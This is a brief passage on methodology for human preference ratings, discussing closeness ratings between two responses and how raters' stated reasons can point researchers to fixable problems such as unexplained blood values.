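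Asking raters how close two responses are might be more useful than asking for a general explanation. A rater who considers x and y equal should call them very close, while a rater who cannot weigh warmth against exactness may refuse to say how far apart they are. Brocai and Becker suggest collecting closeness ratings to measure how difficult pairs are, but point out that this assumes people can judge closeness reliably.

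Reasons are most helpful when they point to a problem researchers can fix. If a rater writes that she did not understand the blood values, or that her answer depends on what the owner already knows, researchers can explain the values or add the missing background, then repeat the comparison.
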